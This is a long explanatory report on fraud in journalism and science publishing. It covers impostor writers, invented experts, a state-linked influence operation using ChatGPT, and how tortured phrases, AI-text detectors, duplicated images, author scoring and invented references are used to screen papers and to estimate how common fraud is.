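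### The impostor of Caroline Williams

On 19 June 2026 the news section of *Science* published an article about how the heartbeat affects the way the brain handles information, under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist who had not written it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, by Tom Zeller Jr., editor of the science magazine *Undark*, describes how somebody used her name and presented her published work as their own. Unlike Blanchard and Wales, who had to build a record, this impostor had a real one that would hold up to any search.

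The editors at *Science* and the scientists quoted in the article dealt with the impostor only by email. Cutts (2026) recounts in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* that some of them had known the real Williams for years, and one found the tone of "her" message confusing. Williams later saw the first draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written". The editors improved it over several rounds and paid £1,000, which *Science* is now trying to recover.

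The fraud came to light because the impostor kept pitching. In August a *Nature* editor received a pitch about mental illness and interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. It named no researchers and linked to none of the studies it mentioned. Even so, two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams, needed several exchanges before they became suspicious. Brendan Maher of *Nature* told Williams, who posted a warning on LinkedIn with screenshots. An editor at *Science* saw her posts, and the magazine removed the article on 16 September, three months after publishing it. *Undark* had also received a pitch but turned it down only because the idea didn't suit the magazine.

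The impostor's identity is still unknown. Williams reported the matter to the British police, who opened and closed the case quickly. The evidence of AI use comes from the detector Pangram, which flagged the pitch and the first draft as largely machine-written.

Zeller describes the published article as accurate, and the editors at *Science* have found no specific errors in it, but they did find that two of its quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. The science may therefore be right even though some of the reporting was somebody else's. Vijayalakshmi's stolen study was similar in that it was genuine research under false names.

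In this case the false pitches also harmed Williams, who doesn't know how many editors received a poor one under her name and decided never to work with her. The finance journalist Ruth Jackson-Kirby found articles published under her name on the website FinanceBuzz that she hadn't written. Her author page there showed her real work history beside an AI-generated photograph of somebody else.

### What a commission pays

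The table lists the fees mentioned in these cases. Only two are amounts that somebody definitely received for a fraudulent article. The others are standard or reported rates.

| Publication | Fee | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Wired* | from about $2,500 for long reported features | advertised rate |
| *Science* | £1,000 | paid to the impostor |
| Outrider | $1,000 an article | advertised rate |
| *Dwell* | from 50 cents a word | standard rate |
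| Business Insider | $230 | reported rate |
| Naked Politics | £75 | paid to Blanchard |

Cutts says *Science* usually pays freelancers about $1 a word, roughly seven times what *Clarkesworld* pays for fiction. But unlike someone submitting a generated story, a commissioned writer still has to get the article through editing after submitting it. The impostor spent weeks answering editors' emails and also corresponded with scientists. If this work took 40 hours, the fee came to £25 an hour, not counting time spent on pitches that other magazines turned down.

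Hune-Brown came to think that Goldiee was one real person, probably living in Nigeria or originally from there, for whom even a low American word rate could be decent money. He based this on her writing and social media posts, and on a clumsy but apparently heartfelt essay published six months before ChatGPT's release.

Pay doesn't explain Blanchard's choice of publications very well, since Blanchard wrote for both *Wired* and a site that paid £75. Low-paying publications may have been easier to get into, but they also gave Blanchard bylines to show the next editor. Early on, Blanchard had sent one editor two scholarly papers with the real authors' names covered up. The editor saw through this, but later admitted that he might have fallen for the pitch if he had seen Blanchard's later bylines.

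Previous bylines also helped "Daniel Robson" get published, and his articles appeared more than two dozen times in Canadian outlets. Türkiye Today, a news site that received one of his pitches, concluded in 2026 that he was probably invented and that his articles consistently defended the Moroccan state. The *Ottawa Citizen* ran three of his opinion pieces without paying for them. Les Perreaux, editor of the magazine *Policy Options*, accepted an article partly because other Canadian publications had already printed Robson's work. He called this a "trust cascade", in which publication becomes a credential. Indexing similarly serves as a credential for scientific papers.

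### Experts who do not exist

Some frauds reach newspapers through the people reporters quote. A journalist who needs a comment on sleep or houseplants can post a request on a response service such as Qwoted, which passes it to companies and public relations firms. A firm sends a few sentences from its client's "expert". The journalist has a quotation within the hour, and the client's name appears in the newspaper, often with a link to its website. Search engines treat links from established news sites as a sign of quality, so the link can help the client sell more.

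Pitches can work even when the expert they offer does not exist. In April 2025 Press Gazette reported that companies selling vapes, sex toys, CBD oil and essay-writing services appeared to be among those using AI to supply expert comment. By January 2026 it had a list of 50 experts who apparently did not exist, which left out real people who had exaggerated their qualifications. *Inside the media's fake expert problem* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50 had appeared more than 1,000 times in British publications.

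In September 2026 Press Gazette reported on a supposed art therapist from Cyprus, "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", whom news outlets had quoted more than 30 times in recent months. She was the resident expert for a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. She had given advice on low-effort self-care in *Forbes*, on crying in *Glamour*, and in *Vice* on which wall colour would calm readers' dogs. Qwoted removed her profile after her details proved false.

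It is hard to say how common such experts are. For *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) checked 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British news brands, and found more who were probably fake. But they chose those brands because earlier investigations had caught them publishing such material, so the sample can't give a rate for the British press.

The use of false experts resembles the paper-mill trade more closely than the use of invented reporters does. Newspapers don't pay the experts they quote, just as journals don't pay their authors. A company pays to get a name into print because search engines count the accompanying link, much as universities count papers. The same invented expert can be quoted in dozens of articles, and the reporters do the writing.

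### Individuals and businesses

The person behind Wales says he worked alone, and Goldiee probably did too. Nobody knows who was behind Blanchard or the false Williams, but one person with a chatbot and an email address could have done either. Their output was also modest. Goldiee's byline appeared on dozens of articles in more than three years, some of them genuine.

The pitches at The Tyee are harder to classify. Krichel asked two of the three senders for examples of their work, and both sent a link to the same portfolio website, where the articles carried a third name. One sender, a young man who said he lived in Nigeria, told her on a video call that he had no plans to interview anybody. He denied sending the other email. He may have been using several names, or several people may have been sharing a website and a template. Jimmy Thomson, who edits Canada's *National Observer*, nearly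 published an article under a name that *The Washington Post* had linked to the essays removed from Business Insider. That suggests persistence, but one person could still be responsible.

Across the four cases, the Nairobi copywriter's alert service is the clearest sign of a supporting trade. It probably has many honest subscribers, since freelancers want to know which editors are looking for ideas, and nothing suggests that it sells pitches. But like the promoters of chatbot fiction, it makes money whether or not its customers sell anything, and it helps strangers with chatbots find open calls quickly.

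OpenAI has described a more organised operation. On 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, it announced that it had banned accounts originating in Iran that used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict with the United States. The operators placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under seven invented bylines. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), ChatGPT also wrote the covering letters to editors, and the operators set up social media accounts for their journalists. OpenAI thought the pattern fitted a company running influence campaigns for hire, but could not identify the company.

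If OpenAI is right, someone was paying for publication and didn't need the newspapers' fees, which makes this operation the most like a paper mill of the invented-journalist cases. It was still small, at six or seven articles a month, while International Publisher's catalogue listed about 2,000 papers.

The operation bypassed editors as often as it persuaded them. The publisher of the *Port St Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, printed a column by "Ervin Hoskins" without checking who he was, because it came from a small think tank that regularly sent the paper material. Other Hoskins articles appeared on the community pages of the political site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

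## Signs in the text: tortured phrases, chatbot traces and detectors

In April 2021 the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* published a paper on nursing patients after heart valve replacement. One passage describes two bare copper wires wound around a sponge. The passage came from an electronics website's article about a water leak detector, with almost every sentence reworded.

A copied passage can get past plagiarism software if enough of its words have changed. A text spinner, a website that swaps words for synonyms from a thesaurus, can make those changes. It treats each word separately, so it mangles technical terms. One paper mentions "irregular timberland" and "innocent Bayes" instead of "random forest" and "naïve Bayes", two standard methods in statistics.

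Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these garbled terms in *Tortured phrases*. They came across the first few by chance, worked out the original terms, and searched for other papers with the same phrases. Those papers contained more garbled terms. On 25 May 2021 they entered 30 phrases into Dimensions, a database that searches the full text of papers, and *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had more matches than any other journal. The median time from submission to acceptance there had fallen from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021, which left reviewers little time to object to such phrases.

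Tortured phrases are a good sign of misconduct because honest writers have almost no reason to produce them. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, points out that researchers writing in a second language make mistakes but know their field's technical terms. A tortured phrase suggests that somebody ran a text through paraphrasing software, probably because it was not their own. It doesn't show whether that person worked for a mill, and Cabanac and his co-authors thought some authors were padding their own manuscripts.

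### The Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac turned the method into a website, the Problematic Paper Screener (2021), which now runs several searches for suspicious papers. One of them uses a list of tortured phrases. Anyone can propose a phrase, and the administrators add the ones that seem least likely to flag honest papers, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They also collect phrases from comments on PubPeer. The list had grown from 30 phrases to more than 8,000 by February 2026.

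People still have to choose the phrases. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) describes an attempt to find new ones automatically, using a language model to flag words that are unlikely in their context. The best version found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were not tortured.

The screener then searches about 130 million papers in Dimensions for every phrase on the list, and repeats the search every week, according to *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025). Many of the phrases would catch large numbers of honest papers on their own, so some entries have conditions. "Malignant growth" counts only in a paper that also uses the word "cancer", since a spinner usually leaves a few instances of the proper term unchanged.

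A single match is very weak evidence of fraud. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* gives the number of papers each phrase retrieved when the list had 6,545 entries. "Brain organization", a garbled form of "neural network", matched 25,353 papers, many of which must have been ordinary papers about brains. "Corvus corone" is on the list because paraphrasing software can apparently turn the "crow" in "crow search algorithm" into the bird's Latin name. It matched 4,621 papers, presumably including many ornithology papers.

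The Problematic Paper Screener flags a paper only if it has at least five listed phrases or a single obvious one, such as "sign to clamor". About 3% of the papers with at least one match meet this threshold, according to the screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector*.

Finally, somebody reads the flagged paper and, if the phrases are tortured, reports it on PubPeer. Cabanac told The Transmitter, in *Publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, that one awkward phrase may be a coincidence or a sign of weak English. The autism paper had 25 such phrases. A person also has to clear papers that quote tortured phrases to discuss them, as Besançon expected to happen with his own essay.

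By January 2025, the Problematic Paper Screener had found nearly 19,000 papers with five or more tortured phrases. As of 21 September 2026, the 50 publishers at the top of its *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* report had published about 26,300 flagged papers and retracted about 9,300 (35%). Some of the increase since 2025 comes from the longer list of phrases, which catches old papers as well as new ones. The table shows a selection of publishers.

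| Publisher | Flagged papers | Retracted | Share retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
| Wiley (without Hindawi) | 1,269 | 511 | 40% |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |
| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |
| PLOS | 98 | 89 | 91% |

The lowest percentages may partly reflect bad record-keeping, since some publishers mark a paper as retracted on their own website without updating the shared database the screener uses. Publishers are also still retracting papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) describes how IOP Publishing withdrew nearly 100 conference papers, one of which discussed "savvy lattices" (smart grids) and "shrewd homes".

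*Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, compares the screener with a second program that searches the text of papers directly for the listed phrases instead of going through the database. Among Hindawi papers from 2020 to 2022, the screener flagged 3,400 and the new program flagged 2,455, with 1,948 flagged by both. The team examined the top 200 results. In 100 of them, both programs had correctly found the same phrases. Another 48 were false matches, which the team attributed to how the database indexes special characters and figures and to faults in the screener's queries. In the remaining 52, the new program had missed something, partly because it skips tables and reference lists.

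These were errors in finding phrases, and the top 200 results are not a random sample. But the errors are a good reason for a person to open the paper before accusing anyone.

A fixed list also misses any synonym that nobody has added yet. In *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025) instead tried to recover the original term by comparing the suspicious sentence with the document it came from. They succeeded for 23.67% of 300 test sentences, even though they supplied the right source document each time.

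### What chatbots leave behind

Chatbots can reword text without producing tortured phrases. A language model asked to reword a passage will normally keep "random forest", because the two words appear together so often in its training text. Maupin and colleagues' three reworded health papers read like ordinary scientific prose, and a standard plagiarism checker scored them too low for a warning.

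Cabanac could produce tortured phrases with a spinner called Spinbot, but not with the language models he tried. He mentioned this while correcting SAGE, which had suggested in a retraction notice that tortured phrases can indicate the use of a language model. The retracted paper, on coronary arteries, came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. SAGE corrected the notice in January 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*. Besançon got something close to spun text from a language model, but only by having it replace every word of his abstract with a synonym.

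Tortured phrases haven't disappeared yet. The screener lists 657 flagged papers from one IEEE conference held in 2024 and 418 from another, so some authors or mills were apparently still using spinners more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Cabanac worries that language models may eventually learn tortured phrases from the papers that contain them.

Some authors paste in more of a chatbot's output than they meant to. The screener looks for phrases such as "Regenerate Response", the label of a button in an early version of ChatGPT, and "As an AI language model, I cannot". These leftovers are nearly conclusive evidence that a chatbot wrote the passage and that no author, reviewer or editor read it properly. But they are very rare. By January 2025 the screener had found just over 70 papers with them.

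Leftover chatbot phrases are rare partly because most machine-written text never contains them, not just because people edit them out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts and told the models to return only the abstract. Only 349 of the 91,953 usable rewrites, or 0.4%, came with a conversational opening such as "Here is a rewritten version:" or a closing remark.

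Language models also overuse certain words, such as "delve". Researchers can estimate how many papers were written with a model's help from how much more often these words appear after ChatGPT's release than before. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates of at least 13.5% for biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and up to 22% for computer science papers by September of that year.

This method works on large groups of papers but not on a single paper, because people wrote "delve" long before chatbots did. The words that chatbots overuse also change. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the vocabulary of their 23 models and found abrupt shifts between some generations, so a list of telltale words from 2023 will work poorly on text from 2026.

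Editors of magazines and news sites mostly report a different kind of sign, in the plot or the pitch. Stories in which three scientists save the Earth were typical at *Clarkesworld*, and The Tyee's three editors noticed that the pitches they received were nearly identical. An editor who saw only one of these stories or pitches might have thought it merely dull. Mill templates and formulaic titles also look suspicious mainly when someone compares a few dozen of them.

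### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector estimates whether a single text is machine-written, even when it contains no telltale phrase. Many detectors are language models trained on examples of human and machine writing to distinguish the two. The detector gives each new text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-written text but also wrongly flags more honest writers.

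A detector score comes without an explanation, so an author accused because of a 98% score has nothing specific to answer. When the evidence is a tortured phrase such as "savvy lattices", an editor can show the author the words and ask where they came from.

Venues are using detectors anyway. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check every submission to its 2026 position paper track. NeurIPS rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. *PNAS Nexus*, a sister journal of *PNAS*, lists Pangram among its tools for assessing submissions.

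Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 *PNAS* abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.02%, and the true rate for abstracts like these is very unlikely to exceed 0.11%. They also tested it on 400 machine rewrites from each of the 23 models, counting a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human. It missed 6.5% of those from GPT-5 and 79.8% of those from the newest model they tested, which was one of Meta's. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, where paper mills have been most active.

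On these figures, a positive result from Pangram deserves to be taken seriously, but a negative one means little. *Wired* received two reassuring results for the Margaux Blanchard article that its editors later concluded was AI-generated. The test has limits because Pangram may have trained on some of the abstracts, which had been public for years, and its maker withdrew the tested version on 30 September 2026. The abstracts also came from a leading journal and were far more polished than ordinary submissions. Free detectors did much worse, and four of them missed more than two thirds of the rewrites from each of the 23 models.

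### New models and old detectors

Nakajima and Mizuno mainly wanted to find out what happens to a detector when people switch to newer language models. They used 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model summarized human-written abstracts as lists of points, then wrote new abstracts from the lists. The researchers trained their own detectors on these pairs of human and machine abstracts, and set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the human ones.

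Detectors trained on a model's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. Journals rarely have such a detector, because authors can start using a new model the day it is released, before anyone has trained a detector on it. So the researchers also trained detectors only on the same company's earlier models. For 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, these detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for the newest Meta model.

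The decline was sudden, and a detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained on a 2024 Alibaba model caught 86% of the rewrites from that company's August 2026 model, while one trained on GPT-4 caught almost nothing from GPT-5 onwards. The failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models also failed on older text, catching at most 0.2% of the rewrites from GPT-4. This matters because journals receive text from old and new models at the same time.

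One remedy is to run a separate detector for each model and flag a paper if any of them flags it. This caught 98.6% of the rewrites from even the hardest model to detect, but it also wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, or about one in eight. Each detector alone wrongly flags 1%. If those errors were independent, 23 detectors together would wrongly flag about 21% (1 − 0.99^23), so the errors overlapped to some extent.

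The researchers also trained a single detector on rewrites from all 23 models. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of the rewrites from the newest model.

In supplementary tests, Nakajima and Mizuno found a better option than the two bad outcomes presented in their abstract. They set one common standard for the 23 separate detectors, so that together these wrongly flagged about as few human abstracts as the single detector did. The group still caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites per model, though it missed one in six from the newest model. So screening can work reasonably well for anyone who collects text from every new model and retrains each time. Few journals could do that themselves, and a journal that buys a detector depends on its maker to do it.

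The experiment covers abstracts from only one journal and leaves out Google's and Anthropic's models. It also tests complete rewrites, whereas many authors use a chatbot to fix a few sentences.

### Writers using English as a second language

A small 2021 test by Cabanac and his colleagues shows how honest authors can get a score that suggests a machine wrote their text. They ran 50 abstracts from well-regarded applied mathematics journals through a detector that OpenAI had built for an early language model, and none scored above 90%. After they used Google Translate to turn the same abstracts into Chinese and back into English, 10 scored above 90%. So did 18 of 50 abstracts that they translated from a Chinese journal.

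That detector often classified papers written in Chinese and translated by machine as synthetic, even though a person had done the research and the writing. The test was small and the detector is long out of date, but the problem persists. Nakajima and Mizuno cite a 2023 study in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones, and a 2026 study in which the rate of wrong flags changed after professional editing. Their own nearly perfect result for Pangram doesn't show whether it has the same problem, because they did not separate the human abstracts by the authors' first language.

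Many such writers also use chatbots to polish their English, so a detector can correctly flag their sentences as machine-written and still lead an editor to suspect an honest author.

### Machine-written does not mean fraudulent

All 91,953 rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment were machine-written but reported real research, so a detector that flagged every one would have been right about the writing without finding any invented data. A text detector can also miss fraud, because it cannot detect that someone has changed the author names, as happened with Vijayalakshmi's stolen study.

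Venues have different rules on AI, so a correct detector result is enough to decide a case at *Clarkesworld*, while a journal editor may still have to find out what the author used the chatbot for. A newsroom usually cares most about whether the interviews took place, which an editor can't determine from the prose.

Fraud may leave faint traces of its own in the writing. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud, such as invented data or manipulated images, with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. The fraudulent papers used fewer adjectives and more jargon, which Markowitz takes as a sign that people give less detail when describing things that never happened. A statistical model using more than 100 language features told the two groups apart with 71.6% accuracy. It caught 75% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of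 the genuine ones.

Half of the papers in that test were fraudulent. In a journal where one in fifty submissions was fraudulent, a screen with the same error rates would flag about 15 fraudulent papers and 314 genuine ones among every 1,000 submissions, so about 95% of the flagged papers would be genuine.

### Correcting the estimate for cancer research

The same calculation applies to the largest attempt to find mill papers by their wording. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in the *BMJ*, flagged 9.87% of cancer papers because their titles and abstracts resembled those of retracted mill papers, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote them. Its classifier scores each sentence of the title and abstract separately and averages the scores, but the result doesn't show which features of the text led to a flag.

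The flagged share is not the share of mill papers, because the model misses some mill papers and wrongly flags some genuine ones. Its sensitivity is the share of mill papers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of mill papers, then

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the mill papers that the model caught and the second part counts the genuine papers that it wrongly flagged. Solving for *p* gives

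*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Scancar and colleagues tested the model on papers from the Retraction Watch database. It flagged 239 of 276 mill papers and left alone 263 of 275 presumably genuine ones, for a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 95.6%. Correcting the flagged share of 9.87% for these error rates gives a true share of (0.0987 + 0.956 − 1) ÷ (0.866 + 0.956 − 1), or 6.7%. In a larger test, it flagged 2,698 of 3,094 suspect papers that image experts had collected, and it left alone 3,073 of 3,100 others. The specificity was 99.1%, and the same correction gives a true share of 10.4%.

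The difference between 6.7% and 10.4% comes almost entirely from specificity. About nine papers in ten are genuine, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The next table keeps sensitivity at 87% and lowers specificity a few points at a time.

| Specificity | True share of mill papers | Share of flagged papers that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.3% | 9% |
| 97% | 8.2% | 28% |
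| 95% | 5.9% | 48% |
| 93% | 3.6% | 68% |
| 91% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 90% | none | all |

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the papers their model flagged may be genuine, assuming that 10% of all papers in the field come from mills. But at the specificity measured in their first test (the share of genuine papers the model left unflagged), the model would then have flagged 12.6% of papers, and it flagged only 9.87%. With the mill share corrected to 6.7%, about 41% of the flagged papers would be genuine. At the same flag rate, a difference of nine percentage points in specificity would change the estimated mill share from one paper in ten to none.

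Specificity is probably lower on ordinary papers than in the tests, especially on papers by Chinese authors. Only 5% of the genuine papers in the training data had Chinese authors, and all of those had appeared in *Cell* or three other elite journals, so they don't resemble an honest but routine study from a provincial Chinese hospital.

Scancar and colleagues see no sign that the model flags Chinese authors too readily, because 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the test papers. This is weak evidence, because only mill papers can be missed. The genuine half of the test papers included few from China, so the mill half must have been about 90% Chinese to bring the overall figure to 47%. The model therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as other mill papers, which doesn't show how often it wrongly flags genuine papers from China.

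The results by country rule out the bottom of the table as a description of all papers. The model flagged only 2% of American cancer papers, so it can't be wrongly flagging 10% of genuine papers everywhere. Any large loss of specificity must be concentrated in particular groups of papers. Chinese papers are the obvious candidate, because the model flagged 36% of them and they make up 68% of everything it flagged.

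Applying the formula to China alone, with the figures from the larger test, gives a true share of 40%. If the model performed very poorly and wrongly flagged one in five honest Chinese papers, the Chinese share would still be 23%, and the share for the whole cancer literature would fall from about 10% to about 7%. The model would have to wrongly flag about 36% of honest Chinese papers for errors to account for the entire Chinese result.

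The model may also miss mill papers. It flagged only 72% of 873 cancer papers in which earlier researchers had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. Not all of those papers came from mills, but if the model caught only 72% of mill papers, the estimate from the larger test would rise from 10.4% to 12.6%.

The false-positive rate on ordinary Chinese cancer papers is missing. Scancar and colleagues suggest that future researchers manually verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese publications, which would provide this rate.

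## Signs outside the text: images, references, identities and networks

A chatbot can make a mill's sentences read well, but the paper still needs figures, numbers, references and a list of authors. Each of these can show signs of fraud however good the prose is, though some of the same signs appear in honest papers. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* argues that signs in the text will fade as mills' technology improves, but that a seller will always have to group authors who have never worked together.

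### Images that recur across papers

When two studies of different patients or different cells contain the same photograph, either somebody made a mistake or at least one of the experiments did not happen as described. Volunteers report such pairs on PubPeer. Richardson and colleagues collected the reports made before February 2024 and drew a network, with a point for each paper and a line between any two papers that shared an image. They dropped groups of fewer than 30 connected papers. They also checked five random lines in each remaining group and dropped the group if any of them concerned something other than a shared image.

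The remaining network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 lines, each joining two papers that shared images, so each paper shared images with nearly four others on average. The papers fell into 20 separate groups, the largest with 622 papers. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network.

An algorithm then split the groups into clusters of papers that shared images mostly with one another. If a mill makes papers in batches from a fixed stock of images, each cluster should correspond roughly to a batch, and its papers should appear at about the same time with the same few publishers. The team measured each cluster's spread across years and publishers using entropy, which is zero if all the papers appeared in one year and three bits if they are spread evenly over eight years. Nearly every cluster large enough to test was far more concentrated, by year and by publisher, than chance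 would produce.

Richardson concludes that mills work "wholesale, not custom-made". If hundreds of clients had ordered papers separately, with their own deadlines and lists of acceptable journals, the same stock of images would probably have been scattered across many years and publishers. He also thinks editors probably cooperated. The network can't show this, because it doesn't include who handled the papers, and a journal with careless reviewers would look the same.

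The people who report duplicated images may account for some of the clustering. Someone who finds one bad paper will probably look next at the same journal and the same year, and duplicates in journals that nobody examines never enter the network. The effect would have to be strong to produce the pattern in nearly every cluster, but PubPeer data can't rule it out.

Honest laboratories also duplicate images, for instance by inserting the wrong file. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 20,000 papers that found inappropriate duplication in 3.8% of them, with signs of deliberate manipulation in at least half of those cases. A mistake is a less likely explanation when the same image appears in papers from different hospitals with no authors in common. Even then, an author who paid a company to do the experiments might not know that it sold the image to someone else.

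About 58% of the papers in the network were published between 2018 and 2020, and only 2.3% in 2022 or later. Much of that drop must be due to delay, since duplicates take time to notice. Some of it could be due to newly generated images, which have no earlier copy to match.

### Scoring the author list

Bernhard Sabel edits a neurology journal in Germany. In 2022 a company in Guangzhou offered him money for each of its articles he published. He played along and asked for references, and the company sent a list of 98 papers it said it had helped to publish.

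*Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring rule that uses only details about a paper's authors. The researchers started with 215 neurology articles, 44 of which looked suspicious to an experienced editor, and sent the authors a questionnaire. Authors answered the question about providing original data for only one of the 44 suspicious papers, compared with 46 of 48 unsuspicious ones. The suspicious papers tended to come from hospitals and to list a private email address for the corresponding author. The rule adds up points for these details and flags any paper that scores more than two.

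| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Corresponding author uses a private email address | +1 |
| Hospital affiliation | +1 |
| Country with at least 20 retractions labelled as paper-mill work | +1 |
| Institution with no more than 200 publications in its history | +1 |
| Institution with more than 1,000 publications | −1 |
| More than 15 authors | −1 |

A doctor at a small hospital in Lahore who writes from a Gmail account scores four, whatever the paper contains. A doctor with the same kind of account at a Shanghai hospital with more than 1,000 publications scores two and is not flagged. The country point is not adjusted for how much research a country produces. China had 2,463 retractions with the label and Saudi Arabia had 20, but papers from either country get one point.

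Sabel and colleagues tested the rule on 400 known fakes and 400 presumably genuine papers. It flagged 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of the others. Among 1,000 biomedical papers from 2023, it flagged 16.3%. Correcting for false positives, as with the cancer estimate, lowers the estimated share of fakes to 5.8%, and only about one in three flagged papers would be fake.

Even the corrected share of fakes, 5.8%, depends on a false-positive rate that may be out of date. The test used genuine papers from 2000 and 2010 because mills were rarer then. A simpler rule flagged any paper with both a private address and a hospital affiliation, and it wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine papers from 2000 and 8% of those from 2010. The rate may well have kept rising as more hospital doctors published. If the final rule wrongly flagged 15% of genuine papers from 2023, instead of 11.5%, the corrected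 share would fall to 1.6%.

Sabel's indicators also flagged 96 of the 98 papers on the Guangzhou company's list. This is good evidence that they can identify that company's customers. But the list contains no honest papers for comparison, and the indicators may not work as well on other mills' customers.

An earlier version of the rule, posted in May 2023, also counted the lack of a foreign co-author as a sign. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience journal retracts 13 papers at once*, that version wrongly flagged 44% of genuine papers, and the biologist Carl Bergstrom called it "a coin flip". The comparison was a little unfair, since a coin flip would miss half the fakes and this method missed far fewer. But it was right to drop the foreign co-author criterion from the final rule, because some sellers recruit locally while others recruit worldwide. The customers Abalkina traced to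 International Publisher worked in at least 39 countries, and about a tenth of the papers in the ARDA journals that Richardson and colleagues examined had authors from more than one country.

The more serious objection concerns who gets wrongly flagged. Sabel and colleagues flagged two thirds of the Indian papers in their 2023 sample, a third of the Chinese ones and 1% of the American ones. Part of that gap may come from the rule itself, which gives every Indian paper a point from the start. James Heathers, who builds tools for checking papers, told The Transmitter that Chinese doctors who already work 18-hour days can't also run a laboratory, and that their hospitals have put them in an impossible position. That pressure is why many of them buy papers, but an honest doctor at the same hospital, with the same kind of email address, gets the same score as a doctor who buys them.

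Sabel replied that a flag is only a reason to look further. He spent more than a year manually checking the 13 papers in the headline before his journal retracted them. But further scrutiny can also burden honest authors. His questionnaires came with a warning that failing to answer could lead to retraction, and some authors later wrote that they had missed the reminders. If two in three flagged authors are honest, most of these warnings go to people who have done nothing wrong.

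### Co-authors who don't know each other

Many sold papers have authors whose fields or institutions make collaboration unlikely, such as the historian and the chemist on the Omsk survey. Software can look for similar signs across a researcher's whole career. *Beyond genuine collaboration* (2026) reports that researchers associated with mill papers tend to have co-author networks with unusually low clustering, meaning that an unusually small share of the pairs among their co-authors have also published together.

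Suppose somebody buys one place on each of three six-author papers and gains 15 different co-authors, who form 105 possible pairs. If only those on the same paper have published together, there are 10 such pairs per paper and 30 in all. The buyer's clustering coefficient, the share of co-author pairs who have published together, is therefore 30 ÷ 105, or 0.29. A scientist who writes three papers with the same five colleagues has a coefficient of 1.

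A statistician who helps unrelated teams, or a young researcher who has moved between three laboratories, would score as low as the buyer. The measure is therefore more useful for finding a group of odd papers than for judging one person.

Requests to change the author list are another sign. Ursić and colleagues have received more of these requests in recent years, mostly after acceptance, when somebody buying authorship can be sure of getting a publication. Of the seven kinds they distinguish, they are most suspicious of requests to add or promote somebody to first, last or corresponding author, because hardly anyone earns the most prestigious positions after the paper has been submitted. An author added to the middle of the list may have run an analysis that the reviewers asked for. An author who leaves may disagree with the revisions, or may have been forced out by a more powerful colleague.

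### References to papers that don't exist

Language models often make up references, with plausible titles and sometimes the names of real scientists. An editor can check a reference by searching for its title, so this sign takes less judgement to assess than most.

The widely quoted estimate of about 146,900 invented references in 2025 comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team searched two large research databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, allowing for small differences in wording, and found 95.1%. Many of the rest were news articles, websites or titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model removed the non-academic sources and cleaned up the titles, leaving 1.54%, which the team searched for on Google Scholar.

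A title that was still missing didn't prove that the reference was invented, because some references failed to match even before chatbots existed. That failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as invented. The table gives the excess for August 2025, the last month in their data.

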